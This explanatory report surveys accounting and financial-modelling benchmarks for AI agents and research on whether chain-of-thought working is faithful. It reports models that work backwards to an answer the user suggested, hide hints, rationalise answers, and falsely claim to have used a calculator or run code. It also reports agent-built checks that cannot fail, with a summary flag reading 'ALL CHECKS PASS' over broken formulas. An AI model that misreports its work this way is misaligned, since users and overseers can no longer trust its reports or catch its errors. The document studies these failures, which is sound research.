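Later tests are similar to AccountingBench but don't replicate it, and the most encouraging one is informal. In *Claude is my accountant now*, Moriarity (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a year of bank and card-payment records from a small software business with about $20,000 of revenue. The model responded with several questions, including what the opening balance was and whether payments to the two partners were distributions of profit. It produced an income statement, a balance sheet and supporting schedules in under six minutes. Moriarity found that its closing cash figure of $2,728.70 exactly matched the sum of the real balances, $2,638.11 at the bank and $90.59 at the payment processor.

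This was a real test, because the two balances came from outside the model's reports, and a missing or duplicated transaction would normally have shown up as a difference. But a matching cash balance doesn't show that the model classified each payment correctly. The business began the year with $1,822.96, made a profit of $14,905.74 and paid $14,000 to its partners, which leaves $2,728.70. If the model had mistaken a $500 payment to a partner for a business expense, profit and distributions would both have been $500 lower, and closing cash would have been the same. Moriarity also knew the business well and described the task as relatively easy. He reports that the experiment worked equally well for a busier company, but gives no figures for it.

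Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *APEX-Accounting*. They wrote 160 tasks for ten invented companies, each frozen at the end of a month, and gave nine models access to spreadsheets, code and accounting software. Experts wrote an average of about 14 pass-or-fail criteria per task. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly every time.

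The test deliberately uses companies whose tasks three leading models found difficult, so its scores understate how models would do on ordinary bookkeeping. It also covers only one month-end per company, so it can't show whether errors build up over a year, as they did in AccountingBench.

Mercor built the test with the finance software firm Ramp. In Mercor's summary of the results, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may find a discrepancy early and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. This fault would be especially damaging in a bookkeeper. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models and found seven in which the model dropped or contradicted something it had already worked out correctly. More often, the model found the right documents but applied the wrong rule or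 used the wrong figure from them.

In one published example, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 treated the agreement between two balances as proof that nothing was wrong. A law firm sometimes paid costs on a client's behalf, which it should record as an asset because it expects the client to repay them. The model had to reconcile the firm's list of these advances with the matching account in its books and check whether the firm had classified its costs correctly. Both balances were $0.00, and the model reported that they reconciled and that the books needed no change in dollar terms.

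The firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense when they belonged among the advances. The fees were in a different account, so comparing the two zero balances could not have revealed the error. The model had retrieved the bills but had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees.

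## Does the written working show how the figures were produced?

Since the table can't show whether the model calculated the profit forward or chose the costs to fit it, a reader may turn to the written working. For year 3 of the coffee plan, it could be three short lines:

- 8,000 customers × $180 gross profit each = $1,440,000
- $1,440,000 − $160,000 marketing = $1,280,000
- $1,280,000 − $740,000 other costs = $540,000

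The sums are right, but the model may not have used them to arrive at $540,000. Researchers call written working faithful if it reports what determined the answer, and they test for this in two ways that can give different results.

### Two tests of faithfulness

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, define both tests on a very small task. A model receives an expression such as 2 × 9 − 19, writes the simpler expression 18 − 19, and then writes the answer, 96. The task uses arithmetic modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so −1 becomes 96.

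The first test, consistency, checks whether the middle step and the answer both match the correct chain, as they do here. In the second test, intervention, someone replaces the 18 with another number, such as 30, and lets the model continue. A model that uses its written step should then answer 30 − 19 = 11, while a model that does not use it will still answer 96.

The first test can't replace the second. Call the original expression e₁ and the middle step e₂. Let f₁ be the correct rule for getting from e₁ to e₂, and f₂ the correct rule for getting from e₂ to the answer. A model that reasons stepwise computes its answer from e₂ alone, as f₂(e₂), while a model that skips the step computes it from e₁ alone, as f₂(f₁(e₁)). When the middle step is correct, e₂ equals f₁(e₁), so both models give the same answer, and a reader can't tell from correct chains which kind of model wrote them.

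To intervene in the coffee plan, an experimenter would change the $1,280,000 in the second line to $1,300,000 and let the model finish. The profit should then become $560,000. If the model still writes $540,000, perhaps because that figure is already in the plan's summary, then the second line had no effect on the answer. A reader who has only the finished plan can't run this test.

Working that faithfully shows how a model produced its figures can still contain errors. When a model uses its written steps, an error in the second line will carry through to the profit, though the model may still get the profit right if it ignores those steps.

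Wang and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on two million of these chains, after replacing some of the middle steps with random numbers and leaving the answers unchanged. When few middle steps were wrong, the networks learned to use them. When the share of wrong steps was above a threshold, they learned to work from the original expression and largely ignore the step they had just written. This makes sense, because a step that is often wrong is less useful for predicting the answer.

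When the data had no errors, using the written steps and skipping them would both have fitted it perfectly, and the networks learned to use the steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours the simpler rule, since reaching the answer takes one operation from 18 − 19 and two from the original expression. These networks had three layers and did only modular sums, so we can infer little about a commercial model from the threshold. But the experiment shows that ordinary next-token training can produce either habit, and that right answers beside faulty working encourage networks to skip the steps.

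### How models add two numbers

Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a network instead of relying on the text it produces. Researchers at Anthropic traced this way how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other found only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Combining the two gives 95.

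When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where the written account leaves out the shortcut behind the answer. The schoolbook method is valid and gives 95, so the explanation would pass a consistency check even though it is a false report of what the network did. This probably happened because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add separately, using whatever internal methods produced right answers.

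The last-digit calculation also appeared in other kinds of text, including a table of a business's monthly customers, revenue and costs, where the model was predicting the next cost. So a model may do some arithmetic while filling in a financial table, even if it doesn't show its working.

Three other models use a method that looks equally unfamiliar on paper. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. Inside each network, a number a appeared as a combination of a itself and the pairs

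cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair is a position on a circular dial with T marks, and a itself is a position along a straight line. Together they form a kind of helix. On the ten-mark dial, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Moving nine marks on from 6 goes past the top to 5, the last digit of their sum, 95. The 100-mark dial and the straight line supply the rest of the number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the network's internal record of that number with its record of the right number. This raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 on their scale. Inserting only what the helix predicted raised it by 7.21, so the helix contains most of the information the network needs for addition. The helix did less well for division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation,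 where a general-purpose summary of the network's state worked better. The networks probably use some other structure for those tasks, including multiplication, which financial plans use often.

Researchers disagree about how widely this account applies. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who attributed arithmetic in language models to a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm. All the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Wang and colleagues studied arithmetic again in 2026, but they used tiny networks built for the purpose, so their results don't show how a current commercial model adds.

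It is more serious for a plan to misstate where an input came from than to misdescribe how a correct sum was calculated. The second error does readers little harm because anyone can redo the sum.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, a calculation that was too hard for it. The prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. Inside the network, the 0.8 came from the suggested 4 and the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. The actual cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, or 0.92 if in degrees.

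Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers suppressed the parts of the network that represented the 4, the 5 or the division, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. But when the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it found the correct root whatever answer the user suggested. Whether the working was faithful therefore depended on whether the model could do the calculation.

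Here the model works backwards internally to find a plug figure. It could do the same in the business plan. The owner's remark about what investors want could set the target, as the suggested 4 did, and the model could choose other costs of $740,000 to reach it, as it chose 0.8. The written working would still go forward from wages and rent to profit.

The cosine case also shows a gap in the intervention test. The model may well have actually calculated the last step, 0.8 × 5 = 4, and might have answered 3 if someone had changed the 0.8 to 0.6. In the coffee plan, raising other costs would likewise lower the profit. The final step passes the test in both cases, but the working doesn't show that the input was chosen to suit the answer.

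Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard that covers this gap. They count written working as a faithful explanation only if the answer depends on its steps and it discloses every critical cause. They also ask for sound reasoning, but less firmly, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. Working that leaves out a hidden target fails the disclosure requirement.

Models often don't mention a suggested answer in their written working, even when it affects their choice. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues summarise, researchers put an answer in the prompt, and the models usually chose it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% (both models date from 2025). Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate how unfaithful the working is, since a model can leave out the hint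 and still have used the steps it wrote down.

### Predicting the answer before the working starts

A model might also settle on an answer early when nobody has suggested one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for this in five small models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The models answered two-option questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from its premises, some social behaviour is acceptable, or a sentence about sport is plausible.

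At each token, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Cox and colleagues recorded the state just after the prompt "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any working. Using 500 questions per task, they separately averaged the states that came before a final yes and those that came before a final no, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference, called a probe, is a direction in the space of possible states. On 500 new questions, they predicted the model's final answer by measuring how closely each state pointed in that direction.

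They scored the probe by its AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen yes case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen no case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. These are averages over the five models:

| Task | AUC before the working | Accuracy without working | Accuracy with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social behaviour | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
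| Sport | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly, and the working made almost no difference to accuracy. On logical deduction, the working improved accuracy and the probe did much worse. Cox and colleagues take this to mean that the models worked out the logical deduction answers while writing.

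The other results fit that account less well. Working helped about as much on sport as on logical deduction, yet the probe still predicted the sport answers well. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from working, more than any other model, but its answers were also the easiest to predict in advance, with an AUC of 0.88. Predicting an answer doesn't prove that it was already fixed, because the probe may detect features of a question that make a yes more likely while the working still helps determine the answer.

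Cox and colleagues then tried to change the answers by adding multiples of the probe direction to the model's state at every token it wrote. For every model and task, this flipped more answers than equally large changes in unrelated directions. Some models then made false claims that supported the new answer. For example, one described the footballer Lionel Messi as a basketball player. In other cases, the facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

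The change continued throughout the working, so these flips show that the direction influences the answer, but not that the answer was fixed beforehand. In a simpler and more direct test, Cox and colleagues took correct responses and replaced all the working with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. When they substituted misleading working, every model changed more than half its answers on the anachronisms task. These models could usually reach the answer without any working, but often followed bad working when they had it. A model can therefore lean towards an answer from the start and still change it because of its written steps.

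These models have at most 9 billion parameters, and the tasks involve no arithmetic. Cox and colleagues also changed the internal state of one reasoning model, which is trained to write long working before answering, but few of its answers flipped, whichever direction they used. So the steering result may not apply to the models people now use for financial plans.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

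Models also produce unfaithful working without hints, probes or edited text. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the two swapped. For example, if the Ajay River in India isn't south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, the salt flat must be south of the river.

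Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the first question correctly in 198 of 200 attempts, in one case by pointing out that the two places are in different hemispheres. It got the reversed question wrong in 126 of 200. In one of these wrong answers, it ignored the hemispheres and argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might convince a reader who saw only one question. In other pairs, models changed the facts, such as by giving different release dates for the same film.

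The full test covered 4,834 pairs of questions and 15 models, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or towards no across all questions of that type, and its wrong answers went the way it leaned. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04% (two pairs), when it wrote extended working first.

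This method can't detect a model that settles on the right answer for no good reason and then writes a good argument for it, so the true rates may be higher. However, changing the order of the words may change which facts a model recalls, so the working in some of the pairs could be an accurate report of different information. Arcuschin and colleagues haven't ruled this out, but they think rationalisation is more likely, partly because the changes in facts and arguments are so systematic.

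The low rates for models that write extended working are encouraging, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less faithful when its limit on working was raised from 1,024 tokens to 64,000. It invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions that it had declined to answer under the lower limit because it lacked information. Requests for business plans often lack information too, and a model that fills the gaps with invented reasons will produce a longer and more convincing explanation than one that points out the gaps.

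### Why long calculations may be different

Many of these findings come from questions that a model can answer without any working, or from prompts with an answer planted in them. A three-year plan, by contrast, requires a long chain of sums. A network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it may not be able to complete the chain unless it writes down subtotals and works from them. If so, the written steps are the calculation, and unfaithful working should occur mostly in easy questions and in prompts with planted answers.

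Good evidence supports this. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) compared the answers three models gave directly with those they gave after writing out their working. One of the tests, AQuA, consists of algebra word problems with five options, so guessing would get about 20% right.

| Model | AQuA, direct | AQuA, after working | Common sense, direct | Common sense, after working |
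|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 34.3% | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 29.1% | 48.0% | 70.5% | 74.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 24.4% | 52.8% | 62.3% | 76.6% |

OLMo2-7B did little better than guessing on algebra when it answered directly, but got more than half the problems right after writing out its working. On most of those problems it had no correct answer beforehand, so the working can't have been a justification of one. Working helped less on common-sense questions, where Mistral-7B did slightly worse with it.

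Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in their small networks. When the original expression had three operations instead of two, the written step was harder to skip, and the networks relied on it more.

The argument is weaker for calculations that a model can't do even with working. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the hint because the cosine problem was hard. Arcuschin and colleagues also found unfaithful working on hard mathematics problems without hints, where models used clearly illogical steps to reach correct answers that they had not justified. In a separate conversation, the same models classified those steps as illogical.

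A correct answer can also follow an incorrect step. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. The equivalent in a financial plan would be an addition error in the working above a correct total. A reader can find such an error by redoing the sums, and finding one suggests that the model didn't calculate the total from the line above it.

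Sums and assumptions probably differ in how well the written working shows where they came from. Wan and colleagues used the probabilities a model gave to each option before it wrote anything to measure how strongly it favoured one. On common-sense questions where Mistral-7B strongly favoured one option, its working was shorter, gave fewer reasons against the alternatives, and more often ended at the option it had first favoured.

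Multiplying 8,000 customers by $300 is like an algebra problem, with one right answer that the model can reach in steps. Deciding that a new customer costs $40 to win is more like a common-sense question, because the model may already be likely to give a familiar figure before it writes anything about coffee. Written working is therefore more likely to be part of the calculation when it accompanies a derived figure than when it accompanies an assumption, where it is more likely to justify a figure already chosen. This is an inference from other kinds of question, since none of these experiments used a financial plan.

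### Claims to have checked the totals or run code

A plan written by a language model sometimes ends with a sentence such as "I ran the figures in Python and all the totals reconcile." Unlike the rest of the working, this sentence describes a specific event, so deciding whether it is true doesn't require a theory of machine reasoning. The totals may reconcile even if the model never ran any code.

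People who check a calculation in a report usually say so afterwards. A language model trained on many such reports can write that a calculation was checked without having checked it.

In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the same cosine without a suggested answer. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation inside the network, but their method can miss some of what a network does. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run code when it had no way to do so.

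Developers now measure how often models make things up, and one recent model does so much less than its predecessors. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises results from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. When prompts called for a capability that the model lacked, Mythos Preview avoided making something up in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. When prompts referred to a missing attachment or left a placeholder unfilled, it avoided making something up in 93.8% of cases.

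These figures come from the company that makes the models. The prompts deliberately asked for something impossible, so the figures don't show how often a model that can run code falsely claims to have done so. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, covers ordinary use inside the company. The failures it describes in 886 real sessions include skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

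According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, earlier Claude models often wrote out both a command and its result, as if a database or another program had run. Someone who saw only the reply might take this as proof that it had. The software that runs a model's tools can keep a log that the model's reply doesn't alter, and a user with access to that log can check whether any code ran.

Suppose the coffee plan comes with a claim that the model verified all nine relations in Python, and the log shows that it ran no code. The nine relations still hold. But if the same reply also claims that the model looked up the $40 marketing cost in an industry survey, the false claim about Python gives the owner a good reason to ask for the survey.

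## How accurate are complete financial models built by AI agents?

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which an agent must build a whole spreadsheet from scratch. The researchers judged the finished workbook, regardless of what the agent wrote about how it built it. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

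The researchers work at Columbia Business School, ESB Business School in Reutlingen and TensorBlock, a company whose service the team used to access some of the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Laude Institute supported the work. OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of the stronger agents in the test, though the results are unfavorable to those agents.

### What an agent had to do to pass

Each task begins with a workbook that contains instructions, assumptions, sometimes supporting data, and a list of questions with blank answer cells. The agent builds the model and fills in the answers. The tasks range from small valuations to models that would take someone with about three years of modelling experience an estimated 33 hours. Of the 101 tasks, 50 are in the two hardest levels. Because each task supplies its assumptions, sometimes several hundred of them, the test measures whether an agent derives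 figures correctly, not whether it can estimate assumptions such as the cost of winning a coffee customer.

Poeltl and colleagues graded the workbooks on 129 criteria, of which between 105 and 126 apply to any one task. The most important is final calculation accuracy, which requires every answer to be right. One wrong or missing answer fails it, and so does a correct number that the agent typed in instead of calculating in the workbook. The other criteria cover how well someone else could read, check and reuse the model. A workbook passes if its answers are all correct and it breaks no more than a few of the other criteria:

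| Importance of the criterion | Number of criteria | Violations allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 12 | 1 (but never accuracy) | Formulas take their inputs from assumption cells |
| Highly important | 41 | 2 | Subtotals add up to the totals above them |
| Important | 52 | 3 | Every assumption shows its unit |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 2 | Zeros appear as dashes |

The allowances exist partly to absorb grading errors. Fixed rules grade accuracy and 19 other criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol grades the remaining 109. On 12 workbooks that experts also graded, Sol wrongly reported violations for 1.8% of the criteria that were met. At that rate, a perfect workbook would pass about 95% of the time. Sol also missed 11% of the real violations, so some workbooks passed that should have failed. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as an upper bound.

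Because an OpenAI model was grading OpenAI's agents against their competitors, the researchers checked for favouritism by having Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 regrade 303 workbooks. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 11.6 points out of 100 under the Anthropic judge and by 11.3 under the OpenAI judge. The 0.3-point difference between the judges is well within the noise.

### Right answers in workbooks that fail

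Poeltl and colleagues tested about 20 agents, each combining one of eight models with a product such as a chat website, a coding tool or an Excel add-in. The top agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the 101 tasks. Many of the weaker agents passed none. The 16% is uncertain because each agent tried each task only once. If the tasks were a random sample of similar work, the top agent's true pass rate could be between about 10% and 24%.

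Agents got the numbers right much more often than they passed the tasks. The most accurate agent answered every question correctly on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and on nine of the 20 hardest tasks (45%). More than 50 tasks were of medium difficulty or harder, so that agent produced at least 30 workbooks with all answers correct. No agent passed more than 16 tasks, so at least 14 of those workbooks failed for reasons other than wrong answers.

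Some of the criteria that don't test whether the answers are correct still matter a great deal. Suppose the marketing formula in the coffee plan contains the number $40 for the cost per new customer, instead of a reference to the cell in the list of assumptions. The marketing figures are correct, but they won't change if the owner raises the assumption to $120. Other criteria are about presentation, and a workbook with perfect answers can fail because it breaks three of the least important ones. Poeltl and colleagues defend the wider standard by pointing out that people use spreadsheets to communicate. When Barclays bought assets of Lehman Brothers in 2008, an unclear spreadsheet led it to buy 179 more than it intended.

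The accuracy results are more relevant to a reader who only needs the figures. A workbook counts as wrong even if 129 of its 130 answers are right, so 59% accuracy doesn't mean that 41% of the figures were wrong.

The product a model ran in had a large effect on its pass rate but a much smaller effect on its accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate, for example, was very different in Codex and ChatGPT. This suggests that better software could make workbooks tidier and easier to reuse without making their answers much more accurate.

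The study has no human pass rate to compare with the 16%. Poeltl and colleagues argue that such a figure would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work. That is reasonable, but without a human pass rate the study can't show whether a typical analyst would do better. Even the researchers' own solutions, which define the right answers, lack some of the documentation and formatting that the agents had to provide.

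### Why the answers were wrong

The researchers looked at every attempt that failed on accuracy and sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line sits unused |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
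| Implementation errors | 11% | Recording a payroll tax payment as money coming in |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

Most people would notice that the agent's market estimate in the last example was about 50 times too large. They would be much less likely to notice the mistakes in the first two rows, because there the workbook calculates correctly from a wrong understanding of the task.

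The coffee plan could easily go wrong in this way. Suppose the owner writes that the company spends $40 on marketing for each new customer, and the agent reads this as $40 for every customer, new or existing. Marketing in year 2 becomes $160,000 instead of $80,000, and the plan shows a profit of $140,000 instead of $220,000. The identities all hold, the formulas work, and $140,000 is a believable profit for a company of this size.

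Misreadings and poor judgement make up a larger share of the failures of stronger agents. Among the 12 stronger agents, which ran on Claude or GPT models, they accounted for 85% of failures, while errors in building or delivering the financial model accounted for 13%. Among the eight weaker agents, which ran on Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen models, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents failed on fewer tasks, but according to Poeltl and colleagues they made as many misreadings and errors of judgement as the weaker ones, if not more.

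As agents improve, readers lose some of the signs that used to reveal a bad financial model, such as a blank answer sheet or a column of error messages. On harder tasks, the agents in this study got more answers wrong but still delivered complete, tidy workbooks with working formulas and rows of checks.

### A daily model over ten years

One task, DayMonthYear, shows how an agent can skip a step and still get a reasonable-looking number. The agent must build a three-statement model with daily periods over ten years, value the company with a monthly DCF, and answer 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that a person would need about nine hours, though they note that no single requirement is hard.

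The task asks for the company's value on 20 July 2027. Excel's net present value function, used in the ordinary way on these cash flows, gives the value on 31 December 2026, which is 201 days earlier. The agent has to move the result forward to the right date. If the company is worth $100 million on the earlier date and the discount rate is 10%, its value on the later date is

$100 million × 1.10^(201/365) ≈ $105.4 million,

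provided it pays nothing out in between. An agent that forgets this step reports $100 million. Nothing about that figure looks wrong, and it follows exactly from the forecast cash flows.

An agent can also get the discount rate wrong. The WACC depends on how much of the company's funding comes from shareholders, and therefore on the value of their shares, which the DCF is meant to estimate. The usual solution is to start with a guess and repeat the calculation until the value stops changing. Suppose an agent guesses that the shares are worth $60 million, calculates the WACC from that, and arrives at a value of $80 million. It should then recalculate the WACC using $80 million. If it stops instead, the value it reports doesn't match the $60 million it used to set the discount rate.

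Some shortcuts even pass a reconciliation. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that instead divides the yearly total of $36,500 by 12 gets $3,041.67 for every month. The February figure is then $241.67 too high, but the months still add up to the yearly total, so a check that compares the two totals doesn't catch the error.

Only one agent, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. It still didn't pass, because it had fixed the dates and the ten-year length, and its model broke when important inputs changed substantially. When asked how much cash had come in from issuing shares, seven agents gave the total balance of share capital, $933.6 million, instead of the correct answer, $26.4 million. Because they all made the same mistake, the wording may be partly to blame, even though the researchers had revised the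 instructions several times to remove ambiguities. But business owners also write ambiguous instructions, and usually nobody revises them.

### Checks that cannot fail

Nearly every agent added a sheet of checks to its workbook, usually with a single flag on the front page showing whether all the checks had passed. The instructions called for this and for comparing the main results with outside benchmarks or similar companies, but most agents compared the results only with other figures in the same workbook.

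In one task, for example, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it fell between the lowest and highest of those five values. An average always does. If a company grew by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, the forecast is 6% and passes the check, even if the company has just lost its largest customer.

The front-page flag can be misleading too. In one workbook, Grok 4.6, a model from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote this formula for it:

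IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30, "FAIL") = 0, "OK", "FAIL")

The formula counts how many of the 24 cells from D7 to D30 contain the word FAIL and shows OK if there are none. But if a check breaks, for example because it tries to do arithmetic on text, its cell contains an error such as #VALUE!. The formula doesn't count errors, so the flag would show OK even if all 24 checks were broken.

Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks, built by several agents, with flags that ignored broken checks. In a related case, the summary page of a workbook by Claude Opus 5 read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculation contained #NAME? errors. A flag like this is worse than no flag because it gives people a reason not to look for errors themselves.

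Fable 5.1 did better than most. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, it often checked results such as profit margins or bond prices against an explicit range from outside the workbook or from its own stated judgement. Sometimes, though, it took the range from the financial model's inputs. Even a well-chosen range would miss many of the errors described above. A valuation that is 5% too low because of a skipped step, or a coffee company's profit of $140,000 instead of $220,000, would fall within almost any sensible range.

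### How errors add up over many steps

People often explain errors in long tasks by multiplying probabilities. If each of a model's n steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them are right with probability pⁿ. With p at 99%, the nine derived figures in the coffee plan would all be right about 91% of the time, and 100 steps would all be right about 37% of the time. To get all 100 steps right 90% of the time, an agent would need to be about 99.9% reliable on each.

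This explains why an agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks. Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) found in *MBABench* that the best overall score on the first version of the benchmark fell from 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks to 72.6 on medium-hard ones. But harder tasks also require more specialised knowledge, so the number of steps is only part of the reason for the drop.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and in a spreadsheet they usually aren't. Suppose the 100 steps are ten formulas, each copied across ten years. If each formula has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 cells are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. On average, one cell in 100 is still wrong. But the chance of at least one wrong cell falls from 63% with independent errors to about 10% with copied formulas. Independent errors usually leave nearly all the other cells right, while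 a wrong copied formula makes all ten cells in its row wrong.

Errors also spread from one period to the next. If an agent forgets to deduct a $100 expense from cash on the first day of the daily model, the cash balance is $100 too high on all 3,653 days. Counting wrong cells would suggest thousands of errors when there was only one. The books in AccountingBench drifted away from the accountant's partly because each month began with the previous month's mistakes.

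Misreadings are even further from being independent. An agent that takes "each new customer" to mean "each customer" will use that reading every time the instruction matters, and will probably use it again when it checks its work. Different agents can also share a misreading, as the seven identical answers of $933.6 million show, and comparing any two of those answers would not have revealed the error.

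Errors can also cancel out or leave the answer unchanged. Yen and colleagues describe a case in which an agent had to add up four quarters of results and chose a range that was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that it still got the expected number. The 37% is therefore a useful warning about long calculations, but it doesn't predict how often a particular workbook will be right.

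### Two other tests of finance work

Results are similar on APEX-Accounting, the month-end bookkeeping test described earlier. Mercor built the test with Ramp and also licenses sets of expert-written tasks, so it has a commercial interest in showing where models fall short. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now lists a top score of 71.5% of the grading criteria, up from 56.4% in July. Models have probably improved, but the test has also shrunk from 160 tasks to 100 and now averages four runs instead of three, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

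The launch results also suggest that failures cluster on particular tasks. According to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, 58% of the tasks had no fully correct answer in 72 attempts, eight by each of the nine models, though at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of them. Running a model again helped on some tasks, but no model solved more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight tries.

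Benchek and colleagues attributed 59% to 79% of the failures they examined to faulty reasoning, depending on the model. Only about a quarter were failures to find information or follow instructions. Poeltl and colleagues categorized failures differently, with misread instructions as the largest group, so the two studies' percentages can't be compared directly. But in both studies, when the strongest models failed, they usually had the information they needed and used it incorrectly.

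Ankura's *Putting AI to the Test* (April 2026) is a smaller comparison. Ankura's team gave the same prompts to Claude for Excel, Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT in Excel, and the free and paid versions of Shortcut. Each had to build a long-range plan, a 13-week cash forecast and an analysis of customer profitability for an invented retailer with about $180 million of revenue. Ankura sells advisory and expert services, including finance work that these tools might replace.

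All five tools produced structurally complete models in seven to ten minutes, but none was ready to use. Every tool either got basic formulas wrong or left the structure incomplete or inconsistent. Ankura did not allow follow-up requests, which it expects would have improved the results. The tools have also changed since April. ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), published in June, states that AI tools first became capable of building strong financial models in February 2026, but still advises accountants to review the results closely.

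## Do models derive their assumptions or supply typical values?

MBABench-2.0 gave agents their assumptions, so its graders could mark every answer right or wrong. The owner of the coffee company wants the model to choose the assumptions too, and most of those have no single right value. Suppose one experienced analyst looks at her records and expects 10% of customers to leave each January and a new customer to cost $60, while another expects 20% and $90. Both views are defensible, but they lead to year 2 profits of $168,000 and $84,000, so a grader who used either plan as the answer key would mark the other wrong.

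A model can work out an assumption from the facts of a particular business, or it can supply a typical value, which is a figure common in plans of this kind. A typical value may be sensible, but it carries no information about that business.

### How far analysts disagree about the same company

Before testing any AI, *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much professional analysts disagree. The researchers, who work at several universities and the Chinese AI developer StepFun, had 1,001 valuation workbooks that analysts had built for commercial work, including two or three independent ones for each of 65 companies. They used one analyst's workbook as the answer key and graded another's workbook for the same company against it on up to nine figures.

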